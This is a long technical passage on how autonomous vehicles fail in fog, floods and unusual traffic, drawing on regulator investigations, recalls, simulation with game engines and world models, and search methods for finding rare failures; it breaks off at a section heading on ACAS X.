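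NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal, according to its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA also revealed crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

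A warning just before a crash is of little use. A car travelling at 110 km/h needs about 124 metres to stop if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If a stationary vehicle is ahead, the warning must therefore come at least four seconds before the car would hit it. A driver who has been relying on FSD may well take longer to react.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which suggests that it would have made no difference to the other six. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented the three.

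Tesla has also said that "direct photon counting", a new way of using the camera's signal, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released this feature or which cars had it. Even if the feature works against glare, fog is a different problem because it scatters light before it reaches the camera.

The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels kept it from identifying and analysing crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

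NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a stage that often comes before a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The latest published step appears to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter of 2 July 2026 in which the agency asked Tesla 24 questions and set a deadline of 12 August.

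NHTSA asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It requested material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" and asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked whether any changes to reduce false alarms and needless braking had caused the system to miss more real hazards.

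NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data used to train and test two versions of the warning software. It also requested ten random examples of each condition that triggers a warning.

If glare hides a vehicle completely, more training can't help the detector find it. But the glare itself is visible in the image, so a network trained on enough examples should be able to learn when the camera is unreliable. A gap in the training data could therefore explain why FSD didn't warn the driver, even if it missed the vehicle because glare had hidden it.

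The public may never see Tesla's answer. Nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the investigation were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

### Emergencies and unusual traffic

Emergencies have produced a different mix of failures. Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 reported crashes, which led to the *PaniCar* experiments. Those crashes could have involved missed detections, distracted drivers or both. Robotaxis have more often caused trouble by stopping in the way.

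In December 2025, a power cut hit 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes videos of Waymo cars at these intersections. Some turned on their hazard lights and stopped without crossing, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to go around them. Waymo paused its service at the time, and again a few days later because of a flash-flood warning.

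A dark traffic light is a fairly ordinary problem, but a citywide power cut creates hundreds at once, so a weakness that would normally delay one car can affect much of a fleet. The stranded cars shouldn't count as separate trials, just as cars caught in the same storm shouldn't.

Stopped cars are most dangerous when an ambulance or fire engine needs to get past. California will introduce fines in 2028 for robotaxis that obstruct emergency vehicles, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026). An obstruction can delay help without causing a collision, so it may not appear in crash statistics.

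In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to fix an error in how their software responded to school buses. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped correctly but then drove on too early because the software had classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and needing to move out of its way.

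Waymo's cars already had features that made them give way to school buses. The problem appeared only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo predicted the intentions of other road users. Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September and began releasing a correction on 5 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions. A shortage of school buses in the training data isn't the obvious explanation, because the cars had detected the buses and the fault appeared with a software change.

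Waymo left the cause field blank on this form too, although it explained the fault in detail elsewhere on the form. A blank field therefore doesn't mean that a company has no explanation or is hiding one. The description in the flood report, however, covers only what the car did.

Road closures have been harder to fix. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 vehicles that could enter closed construction zones on freeways, according to TuttoTech. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo's software update, which recognises these zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the cars down in them. Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

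Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars were involved in 11 further incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. In another incident, ABC News reports in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), a car tried to pass highway-patrol vehicles forming a blockade on Interstate 280. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways in every state.

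Waymo then issued two recalls on the same day in November, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand. The second fault resembles the earlier example of an officer's raised hand at a crash scene.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars could do | Remedy at the latest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stop, then drive on too early | Software update, before the filing |
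| Floods, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow for deep water without stopping | Operating limits, final remedy pending |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | over 3,800 | Enter closed construction zones | Software and operating changes |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter closed lanes and keep driving | No freeway driving, final remedy pending |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fail to stay stopped | Software update, before the filing |

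The vehicle counts are close to the size of Waymo's whole driverless fleet at the time because the cars share much of their software. They indicate how many cars could have had a fault, not how often it occurred.

The construction-zone case also shows that a software update can leave part of a problem unsolved, since the cars mishandled closures in 11 later incidents. Whether the update helped is unclear without knowing how many closures the cars encountered, because 11 errors in 10,000 closures would be a much better record than 11 in 100.

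### Crash rates by weather and light

Two overall crash figures for robotaxis look encouraging, but neither gives separate results for fog, rain or darkness. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The L.A. Times analysed Waymo data collected by NHTSA and found that the vast majority of incidents caused no injuries. The injury figure also has no comparison group, and many minor crashes between human drivers cause no injuries either.

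To compare crash rates in fog, researchers need to know how many crashes each group had in fog and how many miles it drove there. Crash reports supply only the crash count. The following invented figures show how misleading that count can be on its own.

| | Robotaxis | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of crashes that happen in fog | 2% | 5% |
| Share of miles driven in fog | 0.2% | 2% |
| Crash rate in fog, relative to the group's own average | 10 times | 2.5 times |

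Fog raises the robotaxis' crash rate per mile by a factor of 10, compared with 2.5 for human drivers. Fog seems to be a smaller problem for the robotaxis when only crashes are counted, since they rarely drive in it, perhaps because their operator suspends the service.

The robotaxis could still be safer than human drivers in fog. If their average crash rate were one fifth of the human average, their rate in fog would be 10 × 0.2 = 2 times the human average, while the human rate in fog would be 2.5 times that average. Fog would have removed most of the robotaxis' advantage. Comparing their crash rate in fog with their own average shows whether they are more dangerous than usual, but showing that they are more dangerous than human drivers requires comparing both rates in fog.

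Researchers can make the automated and human-driven groups more alike by matching each automated vehicle's crash with human crashes on similar roads at similar times. This helps because robotaxis mostly drive in cities, while people also drive on country roads. But if the study includes only crashes, it can show how crashes differ between the groups without giving the chance of a crash per mile in fog or at dusk.

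Reporting also differs, because a robotaxi operator may have to report a minor bump that two human drivers would settle between themselves. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a system can beat it and still do worse in fog than a careful person.

Rare conditions make all these comparisons slow. To show that its death rate in fog was no higher than the national average for all conditions, a company would have to drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death in fog alone. A fleet that drove 0.2% of its miles in fog would have to cover about 138 billion miles in total.

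### Missing encounters and uneven reporting

Tesla's total fleet mileage doesn't show how many of the miles were in fog, whether FSD was driving, or how often the driver had to take over. Yet Tesla has cited that mileage as evidence that FSD can react safely to strange situations, "no matter how rare". In a public statement listed in NHTSA's July letter, the company said its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day.

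NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, which would separate FSD from manual driving. It didn't ask for mileage by weather, so the data would not be enough to calculate a crash rate in fog. The investigation also leaves out ordinary rain and darkness that wipers or headlights can handle. The nine crashes can't support a conclusion about FSD in bad weather generally.

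The count of stranded cars in San Francisco has the same limitation. Five stranded cars would be a failure rate of 50% if 10 Waymos met deep water on 18 November, but 2.5% if 200 did. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it provides over half a million trips a week, but that total doesn't show how many cars met deep water, because almost all of those trips were on dry or merely wet roads.

Service pauses make the record harder to interpret, because a storm with no stranded robotaxis may only mean that the cars stayed in the depot. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its cars in snow two months later, according to the L.A. Times, so a lack of snow incidents there would be weak evidence that the cars can handle snow.

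The record also depends on how incidents come to light. NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo and school buses after a media report of a single event. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a public register of incidents involving commercial robots, relies entirely on press reports and has no linked regulator's document. A robotaxi that blocks a busy San Francisco street is likely to be filmed, but one that drives through deep water on an empty road at night and gets through safely may leave no public trace, even though it made the same mistake as the car in San Antonio.

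These differences make it risky to rank companies by their number of recalls or incidents. Waymo owns its fleet and monitors it directly, while Tesla's cars belong to private drivers and the company has had trouble identifying the relevant crashes. A company with better monitoring can look worse than a competitor with a less safe system because it detects more of its own incidents.

A more useful record would cover every encounter with a condition, including those where nothing went wrong. For floods, it would include when the car detected the water, the water's estimated and actual depth, and what the car did. Companies probably have some of this information already. Waymo found its school-bus fault while analysing an increase in the rate at which its cars passed stopped buses, but its recall report gives only the 12 citations, not the rate or the number of buses the cars had encountered.

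## Simulated conditions, from weather settings to generated worlds

Even complete fleet records would include only the floods that the cars encountered. Engineers can create other conditions in four ways: altering a recording, building the scene in a game engine, reconstructing a recorded drive in three dimensions, or generating the scene with a world model, a neural network that produces sensor data and updates it as the car moves.

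| Method | What engineers can change | What limits it | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered recording | Weather, sensor faults | Streets, traffic and the car's path stay as recorded | No |
| Game engine | Weather, light, streets, traffic, sensors | Simplified weather and artificial-looking images | Yes |
| Reconstructed drive | The car's path, other vehicles' positions | Street and weather stay mostly as recorded | Yes, near the recorded path |
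| World model | Almost anything, through text, maps and driving inputs | The model's own training data | Yes |

### Adding fog to images and lidar

Altering a recording is usually the method that takes the fewest resources. ImageNet-C, a test set that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019, made this method popular. It contains ordinary photographs altered with 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, frost and snow, at five levels of severity. Its fog is a random haze that covers near and distant objects alike, whereas real fog hides distant objects more.

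Later methods use the physics of fog. Droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter other light towards it. The brightness of a pixel in fog is

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd).

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that gets through. That share shrinks as the fog's density, β, or the distance to the object, d, increases. Visibility is about 3/β, so a visibility of 50 metres means a β of about 0.06 per metre.

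Take a pedestrian 30 metres away in this fog, in a dark coat with a brightness of 0.2, against a grey wall with a brightness of 0.4. The share that gets through is e^(−0.06 × 30), or 0.17. If the fog has a brightness of 0.8, the coat's becomes

0.2 × 0.17 + 0.8 × 0.83 = 0.70

and the wall's becomes 0.73. The difference between them has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.03.

Fog weakens lidar more because the laser pulse crosses it twice, out and back. The returning signal is multiplied by e^(−2βd), so less than 3% survives at 30 metres. Droplets also reflect the laser, and if their reflection is stronger than the object's, the lidar records a point in mid-air. Fog barely affects radar, whose wavelength of about 4 millimetres is at least a hundred times the size of a droplet.

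*FogDrive* applies these formulas to its CARLA drives, where the simulator supplies the exact distance to everything in the image. The dataset's three foggy versions have visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. The formula for images uses one brightness for all the fog, which suits an overcast day better than the dataset's night drives, where each lamp lights the fog around it.

The team behind the dataset tested the detector YOLOv8m on the same scenes at each density. The scores are mAP50.

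| Detector | Clear | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| The same, after the best fog-removal method | not applicable | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Trained on fog of the same density | not applicable | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The detector trained on clear images lost 19% of its score in the lightest fog and 61% in the densest. Mahin and colleagues measured an overall loss of at most 3% in real fog, perhaps partly because their fog was thinner, though the road users and scenes also differed.

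Training on fog recovered nearly all of the loss, which suggests that a coverage gap was the main cause. In the densest fog, the detector trained on fog found 59% of vehicles, compared with 25% for the one trained on clear images. It still scored below the clear-weather result, probably because the dataset labels vehicles up to 100 metres away and many of those were too faint to find. But this detector was trained and tested on fog generated with the same formula, so it may have learned features that real fog lacks.

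The lidar results show the effect of lost signal more clearly. A lidar detector scored between 0.76 and 0.78 in the densest fog and between 0.90 and 0.93 in the lightest, whichever of four fog mixtures it was trained on. In the densest fog, the simulated lidar recorded almost nothing beyond 36 metres, and more training can't replace the missing points.

The fog-removal results show a risk in judging simulated images by how good they look. A neural network fine-tuned on the dataset produced images far closer to the clear originals than a simple contrast-boosting method from 2009 did. But the detector did slightly better with the older method in the lightest and densest fog, and about equally well with either in between.

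*FogDrive* includes only vehicles with four or more wheels, so it can't show how fog affects the detection of pedestrians or cyclists. One program drives all the traffic by the same rules, and the only weather is fog. The radar data is the same in every version because the team assumed that fog has no effect on it. The team advises checking any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

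### Choosing which conditions to test

A game engine lets engineers change the whole scene. The driving simulator CARLA, which is built on one, draws streets, vehicles and people from three-dimensional models, and engineers set the cloud, rain, fog, sun position and traffic. It tracks where everything is, so it can label the images automatically and detect every collision.

The operational design domain is a good place to start when choosing which settings to test. An operator might allow its robotaxis to drive at up to 65 km/h, by day or night, in rain and in fog with a visibility of at least 50 metres. That gives four variables: visibility, light, rain and speed. If each has three levels, including the limits, testing every combination takes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 runs.

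Many failures depend on only one or two settings, like the combination of darkness and flashing lights in the *PaniCar* experiments. Pairwise testing covers every pair of settings at least once, which takes far fewer runs. For these four variables, nine are enough:

| Run | Visibility | Light | Rain | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | day | none | 30 km/h |
| 2 | clear | dusk | light | 65 km/h |
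| 3 | clear | night | heavy | 50 km/h |
| 4 | 100 m | day | light | 50 km/h |
| 5 | 100 m | dusk | heavy | 30 km/h |
| 6 | 100 m | night | none | 65 km/h |
| 7 | 50 m | day | heavy | 65 km/h |
| 8 | 50 m | dusk | none | 50 km/h |
| 9 | 50 m | night | light | 30 km/h |

Four variables with three levels each form six pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of levels, for a total of 54. Each run covers six of them, so nine runs can cover all 54 exactly once. The reduction in runs grows quickly with more variables. Thirteen variables with three levels each have 1,594,323 combinations, but 27 runs can cover all the pairwise combinations.

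This method misses most combinations of three settings. None of the nine runs combines 50-metre visibility, night and a speed of 65 km/h, although this may well be the hardest case in the operator's domain. Engineers can add such cases by hand. They also need follow-up runs after a failure, because a failure in run 7, for example, could come from the fog, the rain, the speed or some combination of them.

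### Five detectors and a stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), working at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used CARLA to simulate a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They varied cloud, rain, fog, the sun's direction and the sun's height, with three levels each. They also varied how obstructed the sign was, with four levels from unobstructed to hard to make out. They tested every combination, which took 3⁵ × 4 = 972 runs.

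Those six variables have 150 pairs of settings. A standard 18-run design from industrial statistics covers all of them. Any design that does so needs at least 12 runs, because fog and obstruction alone have 3 × 4 = 12 combinations.

The researchers ran five detectors on the images, all trained on the everyday photographs in COCO, and averaged their confidence scores for the stop sign. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, roughly the distance the car needs to stop on a dry road with a one-second reaction time. The average also had to stay above 0.75 as the car got closer.

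Fog density and the sun's height had the most effect of the weather settings. YOLOv8's confidence varied most when the fog was densest and the sun was below the horizon. Another 1,056 runs used more extreme weather, other obstructions and signs with altered colours and textures. The table shows seven of the failures Vassilev and colleagues describe.

| Weather and light | Sign | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it was reliably above 0.75 |
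|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | Behind a parked ambulance | about 0 | under 13.6 m |
| Night, heavy rain | Behind a parked ambulance | about 0 | about 12.6 m |
| Cloudy day, heavy rain | Behind a parked ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Night, cloud, rain and fog | Behind a parked ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Low sun, cloud, extreme rain, fog | Behind a tree | 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Clear day | Altered | 0.40 | about 8 m |
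| Low sun, dense fog | Altered | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The ambulance caused most of the detection problems in the first four cases. Although it hid only part of the sign, the detectors failed even on a clear day, and the worst weather delayed detection by only another metre or two. With the altered sign, the weather mattered more at the stopping distance, where fog and low sun reduced the confidence from 0.40 to 0.02. But confidence still became reliable sooner in the fog than on the clear day.

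The pass criterion is too lenient for rain because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance in every run. They calculate that the same car would need about 51 metres to stop on wet asphalt, so a detector could pass in heavy rain and still recognise the sign too late.

These cases were selected, so they show that certain combinations can cause failures but not how often failures occurred across the grid. They involve only one kind of object, and the researchers note that CARLA simplifies weather and doesn't blur images at speed. One run combines an altered sign with glare from a sun directly ahead, but the sun's stated height is 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun couldn't shine into the camera.

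The study also used disagreement among the detectors as a measure of uncertainty, which works only if at least one of them finds the object. In a drive with a real car at 25 mph, a person partly blocked the sign and all five detectors missed it at the stopping distance, so they did not disagree.

Testing every combination became impractical as Vassilev and colleagues added variables. They suggest random sampling or a search that concentrates on the settings where detectors do worst.

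### Reconstructing a recorded drive

Reconstruction starts with real streets, so the images look more realistic than CARLA's. *SimScale* used it to create examples of recovery. Engineers can change the car's path or move other vehicles, so a single recorded drive through fog could supply many tests, with the car approaching at different speeds or a pedestrian crossing at different moments.

The original drive still has to contain the rare condition. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a report on the chipmaker's world model, explains that reconstructions have difficulty adding new content or showing a scene under very different conditions. If the simulated car moves too far from the recorded path, the images can contain blur, ghosting, missing areas and floating shapes. A detector might fail because of these defects rather than anything it would meet on a road.

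Developers increasingly combine reconstruction with generation. NVIDIA trained a version of its world model to clean up reconstructed images, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) describes a system that uses both methods. The cleaned images look better, but the model fills in plausible detail where the cameras recorded nothing, so a kerb or parked bicycle on the real street could be missing from the simulated one.

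### The Waymo World Model

World models can produce scenes that no car has recorded. Waymo announced one, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data for its own sensors as well as camera images.

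Engineers can control the model through driving actions, scene layout and written instructions. They can replay a real situation and change what the car does, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can edit the scene layout to change the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can use written instructions to change the weather or the time of day, or to create an entire scene. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with both camera and lidar data.

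Waymo showed simulated scenes of a tornado, a street on fire, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and the Golden Gate Bridge in light snow. Other scenes included a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, furniture balanced on top of a vehicle, an elephant, a lion, and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

These videos show what the model can generate, but not how well Waymo's cars handle it. The announcement contains no failure rates, no count of the scenarios tested and no comparison between generated and real sensor data. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also notes that Waymo shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The company probably has internal results, but outsiders can't judge from the videos how reliable the tests are.

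About two months after Waymo published the flooded cul-de-sac scene, one of its cars drove into deep water in San Antonio. Waymo had a tool that could generate floods, but the announcement doesn't indicate whether the company had tested its driving software in them, or with what results. A useful flood test would also need the water's depth and its effect on the car, which a realistic image of the surface doesn't provide.

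Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an automated "Critic" that looks for bad driving in millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles. Neither total gives much information about driving in floods or fog.

### World models from NVIDIA and Xiaomi

NVIDIA has published much more about how its world model, OmniDreams, works. The company built it from Cosmos, its general video model, and trained it on about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries. At each step, OmniDreams receives a written description of the conditions, the most recent images and a simple map showing the lanes and a box for each road user. It then generates the next camera images and passes them to the driving software, whose response updates the map.

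The one-camera version produces eight frames at a time, and the four-camera version produces 16. The paths of the car and everyone else cannot change within a batch. At 30 frames per second, 16 frames last about half a second, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 7.4 metres. In the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping out in fog, the car had only 7 metres to spare. A car could fail this test because of the simulator's delay, even if its software would have braked in time on a real road.

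Image quality also falls as a simulation continues. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* measures quality with the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos (lower is better). In the best version tested for long simulations, the score rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 between 15 and 20 seconds. An emergency late in a long simulation may therefore look less realistic than one near the start.

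If engineers paste an unusual object, such as an animal, into the first image without adding a box for it to the map, the two inputs conflict and the video can develop defects. NVIDIA trained another version with some of the boxes removed, so that it learned to keep such an object in the scene and move it plausibly. This makes rare obstacles easier to create, but engineers no longer specify exactly where the object goes. Without a box, the simulator would also need another way to determine whether the car hit it.

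Xiaomi's first system generated rain, snow, fog and animals on the road, including tigers. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a newer model that can generate up to 45 seconds of seven-camera video. Xiaomi also connects this model to its own driving software for closed-loop tests. The first system's image-quality scores are weak evidence that its snow and fog are realistic, because they come from nuScenes, a dataset with plenty of rain but no stated share of snow or fog.

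*HelloWorld* (2026), a report on another driving world model, argues that besides producing realistic video, a practical system must cover a broad range of situations, respond to deliberate changes and run efficiently. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as an open question how far photorealistic generation improves a car's planning.

### Coverage gaps in the world model itself

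A world model also learns from recorded examples, so it can have the same kind of gap that engineers want to find in the driving software. OmniDreams searched its data for conditions that ordinary driving under-represents, such as rare weather and construction zones, and gave those clips more weight in training. Reweighting works only for conditions that the data contain.

Pretraining on general video helps fill the gaps, but unevenly. People often film floods from a bridge or a window, and much less often from the front of a car as it enters the water. Ordinary videos also contain no lidar data. When a world model generates lidar for a tornado, it has probably learned what the tornado looks like from video and how lidar behaves from drives in much calmer weather. Xu and colleagues found that rain removes many lidar points. A model trained mostly on dry scans might therefore generate convincing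 images of a rainstorm but leave the lidar nearly intact, which would give the driving software an easier test than real rain.

Faster generation can also make simulated lidar less accurate. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes an NVIDIA system that generates camera and lidar data together. Its faster version, which produces the scene as a continuous stream, did worse than the slower one on every lidar measure.

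Written instructions are also less precise than weather settings. In *FogDrive*, engineers can set visibility to 50 metres. A request for "dense fog" doesn't specify a visibility, and its effect depends on the descriptions in the training data. For OmniDreams, another AI model wrote those descriptions from the video. If that model used the same words for fog with visibilities of 50 and 150 metres, the world model would have little basis for telling them apart.

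A world model could make extreme conditions too much like familiar ones, as FourCastNet did with storms when it had trained without strong cyclones. For example, if asked for exceptionally thick fog, the world model could generate the thickest fog it had often seen. Engineers could check for this by measuring how quickly contrast fades with distance in the generated images and comparing the result with the fog formula.

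Gaps are hardest to find when the driving software and the world model learn from the same recordings. If neither has trained on a flooded underpass, the simulator may produce a shallow puddle, and the car may drive through it safely and pass the test. NVIDIA has turned the world model OmniDreams into driving software. In a comparison, 4.2% of its drives ended in a collision, against 6.9% for a larger NVIDIA driving model. The test used 574 scenes reconstructed from real drives, so it was more independent than a test inside OmniDreams would have been.

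## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

A simulator can produce far more situations than anyone has time to run. A fixed grid of settings spreads the runs evenly, so many of them go to situations that almost any system would handle. Search methods use earlier results to choose the next run, so they can concentrate most runs close to failures.

During development, any failure is useful to engineers because it gives them something to fix. They also want to know which failures are most likely, since a simulator can make almost any car crash by steering an oncoming vehicle into its lane at the last moment. To decide whether a system is safe enough to use, they need to estimate how often it fails.

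| Aim | What the method favours | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Find any failure | Runs that end in a crash or come close | Whether the failure is likely to happen |
| Find the most likely failure | Crashes that need the least unusual conditions | How often the system fails overall |
| Estimate the failure rate | Crashes, with a correction for how often each would occur | Failures that the sampling never reaches |

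### Finding a failure quickly

Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a simulated car to brake for an obstacle. In the harder of two versions, the road had a patch, a little like ice or standing water, whose grip, size and position varied. After 15,000 training runs, the car rarely failed. Random testing needed an average of 30,298 runs to find each of ten failures, and one of them took 131,188.

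Two guided methods were much faster because they learned from the car's failures during training. One used a neural network to predict the risk of failure from the starting conditions. It simulated only the riskiest of many possible tests and needed 24 runs per failure. The other fitted a probability distribution to the earlier failures and drew new tests from it, needing about six runs per failure. Both may miss kinds of failure that never occurred in training.

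The faster method found ten failures in 56 runs, while random testing of the same car on the same road needed about 303,000 runs to find ten. Random testing can be used to estimate how often the car crashes because it draws each condition as often as that condition occurs in the model of the road. Here the estimate is about 0.003% of runs. The guided search produced a crash in 18% of its runs, but that isn't the car's crash rate, because a list of failures from a guided search doesn't show how many ordinary runs the search skipped or how common the conditions behind each failure are.

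Random testing can also mislead if it stops too early. At a failure rate of 1 in 30,298 runs, the car has a 61% chance of completing 15,000 runs, the same number it had trained on, without a failure.

### A search aimed at fog

In *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) searched for failures in fog. SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, concerns hazards that arise without any part breaking. Their tool, AutoSVT, runs in CARLA. CARLA's built-in fog changes camera images but not lidar data, so they added a physical model of how fog weakens laser pulses and reflects some of the light back.

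The added physics had a large effect. The researchers put three driving systems through eight scenarios, ten times each. One of them, InterFuser, passed 82.5% of its runs in clear weather and 76.3% in CARLA's standard fog with a visibility of 50 metres. When the same fog also affected the lidar, InterFuser passed only 50%. No search in the standard simulator could have found these extra failures, because its fog doesn't affect the lidar.

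The search itself tested Apollo, an open-source driving system. It begins with a route, some weather and perhaps a few other road users, then changes one thing at a time. It can add a road user, swap one for a different type, alter a speed, or change the height of the sun or the water on the road. Visibility stays at 30 metres throughout. After each run, the software calculates

score = −(c₁ × E / N + c₂ / d).

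E is the total number of missed objects, false detections and frames in which a road user is among the fog reflections around the car. N is the number of frames, d is the smallest distance between the car and another road user, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A lower score means the run came closer to a failure.

The software keeps any change that lowers the score. It sometimes keeps one that raises the score, so that it doesn't get stuck where no single change would lower it further. It does this less often as the search goes on. Engineers call this method simulated annealing.

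One search began with Apollo turning right on an empty road. The search software added a vehicle ahead, changed noon to night, slowed the vehicle down and finally replaced it with a smaller one. Apollo then failed to recognise the smaller vehicle properly and ran into it.

In 100 simulations, AutoSVT found about four times as many failures as an older tool, DriveFuzz, in the same fog. Li and colleagues averaged the counts over three rounds and checked each failure by hand. But the comparison favours AutoSVT, because they had already identified five circumstances in which fog tends to cause accidents, such as slopes and small road users, and had built these into the search. DriveFuzz is a general tool that doesn't vary the type of vehicle. Li and colleagues also treated two failures as different whenever the car's routes had different start and end points, so the same fault on two streets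 could count twice.

The AutoSVT project's website, *3D Virtual Simulation Framework for SOTIF Validation and Training in Autonomous Driving*, lists 14 weather-related failures. Ten ended in a collision and four in a needless stop or detour. Fairly light fog, with a visibility of 150 metres, was enough to cause six of the failures. In another, Apollo detected an ambulance from some distance, lost track of it when it came closer and entered the zone of fog reflections, and then drove into it.

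The website also describes a crash into a jeep. The crash didn't happen when the researchers repeated the scenario without fog, or with a lower car in place of the jeep. Such repeats help find the cause. *3CSim* (2024), which uses rare cases designed by hand, criticizes AutoSVT for providing only a limited set of representative cases. Researchers also can't use the list to estimate a failure rate for fog, because the search chose the traffic to cause failures.

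### Finding the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way for a system to fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use the word "disturbance" for anything random that affects the system from outside, such as wind or another driver's movements. A statistical model gives the probability of each disturbance at each moment. The method then works as follows:

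1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation.
2. At each time step, the search software picks a disturbance, and the simulator calculates how the system and its surroundings respond.
3. The software receives a reward equal to the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so unusual disturbances cost more.
4. If the run ends in a failure, the software receives a large bonus, R. Otherwise it loses the miss distance, d, which measures how far the run was from a failure.
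5. The software uses the total to improve its choices and starts again.

The total reward for a run of T steps is

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T + R after a failure, or − d without one.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. So among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total has the most probable sequence of disturbances.

Suppose that a car approaches a pedestrian in drifting fog, with one disturbance per second for three seconds and a bonus of 100.

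| Run | Probabilities of the disturbances | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Stops 3 metres short | −2.1 − 3 = −5.1 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Hits the pedestrian | −6.9 + 100 = 93.1 |
| C | 0.001, 0.5, 0.5 | Hits the pedestrian | −8.3 + 100 = 91.7 |

Run B scores highest because its disturbances have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 4,000 for run C. Without the bonus, the harmless run A would have scored highest, so the bonus must be large enough to outweigh the penalty for unusual disturbances. The miss distance matters before the software has found any failure, because it distinguishes a near miss from a run in which nothing happened.

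Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Their version builds a tree of the choices it has tried. It returns most often to the branches with the best results but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

The search doesn't need access to the tested system's internals. It can control the disturbances through random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulator's random draws. Reusing the same seeds reproduces the failure exactly, which helps engineers explain it.

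### Near-collisions with ACAS X

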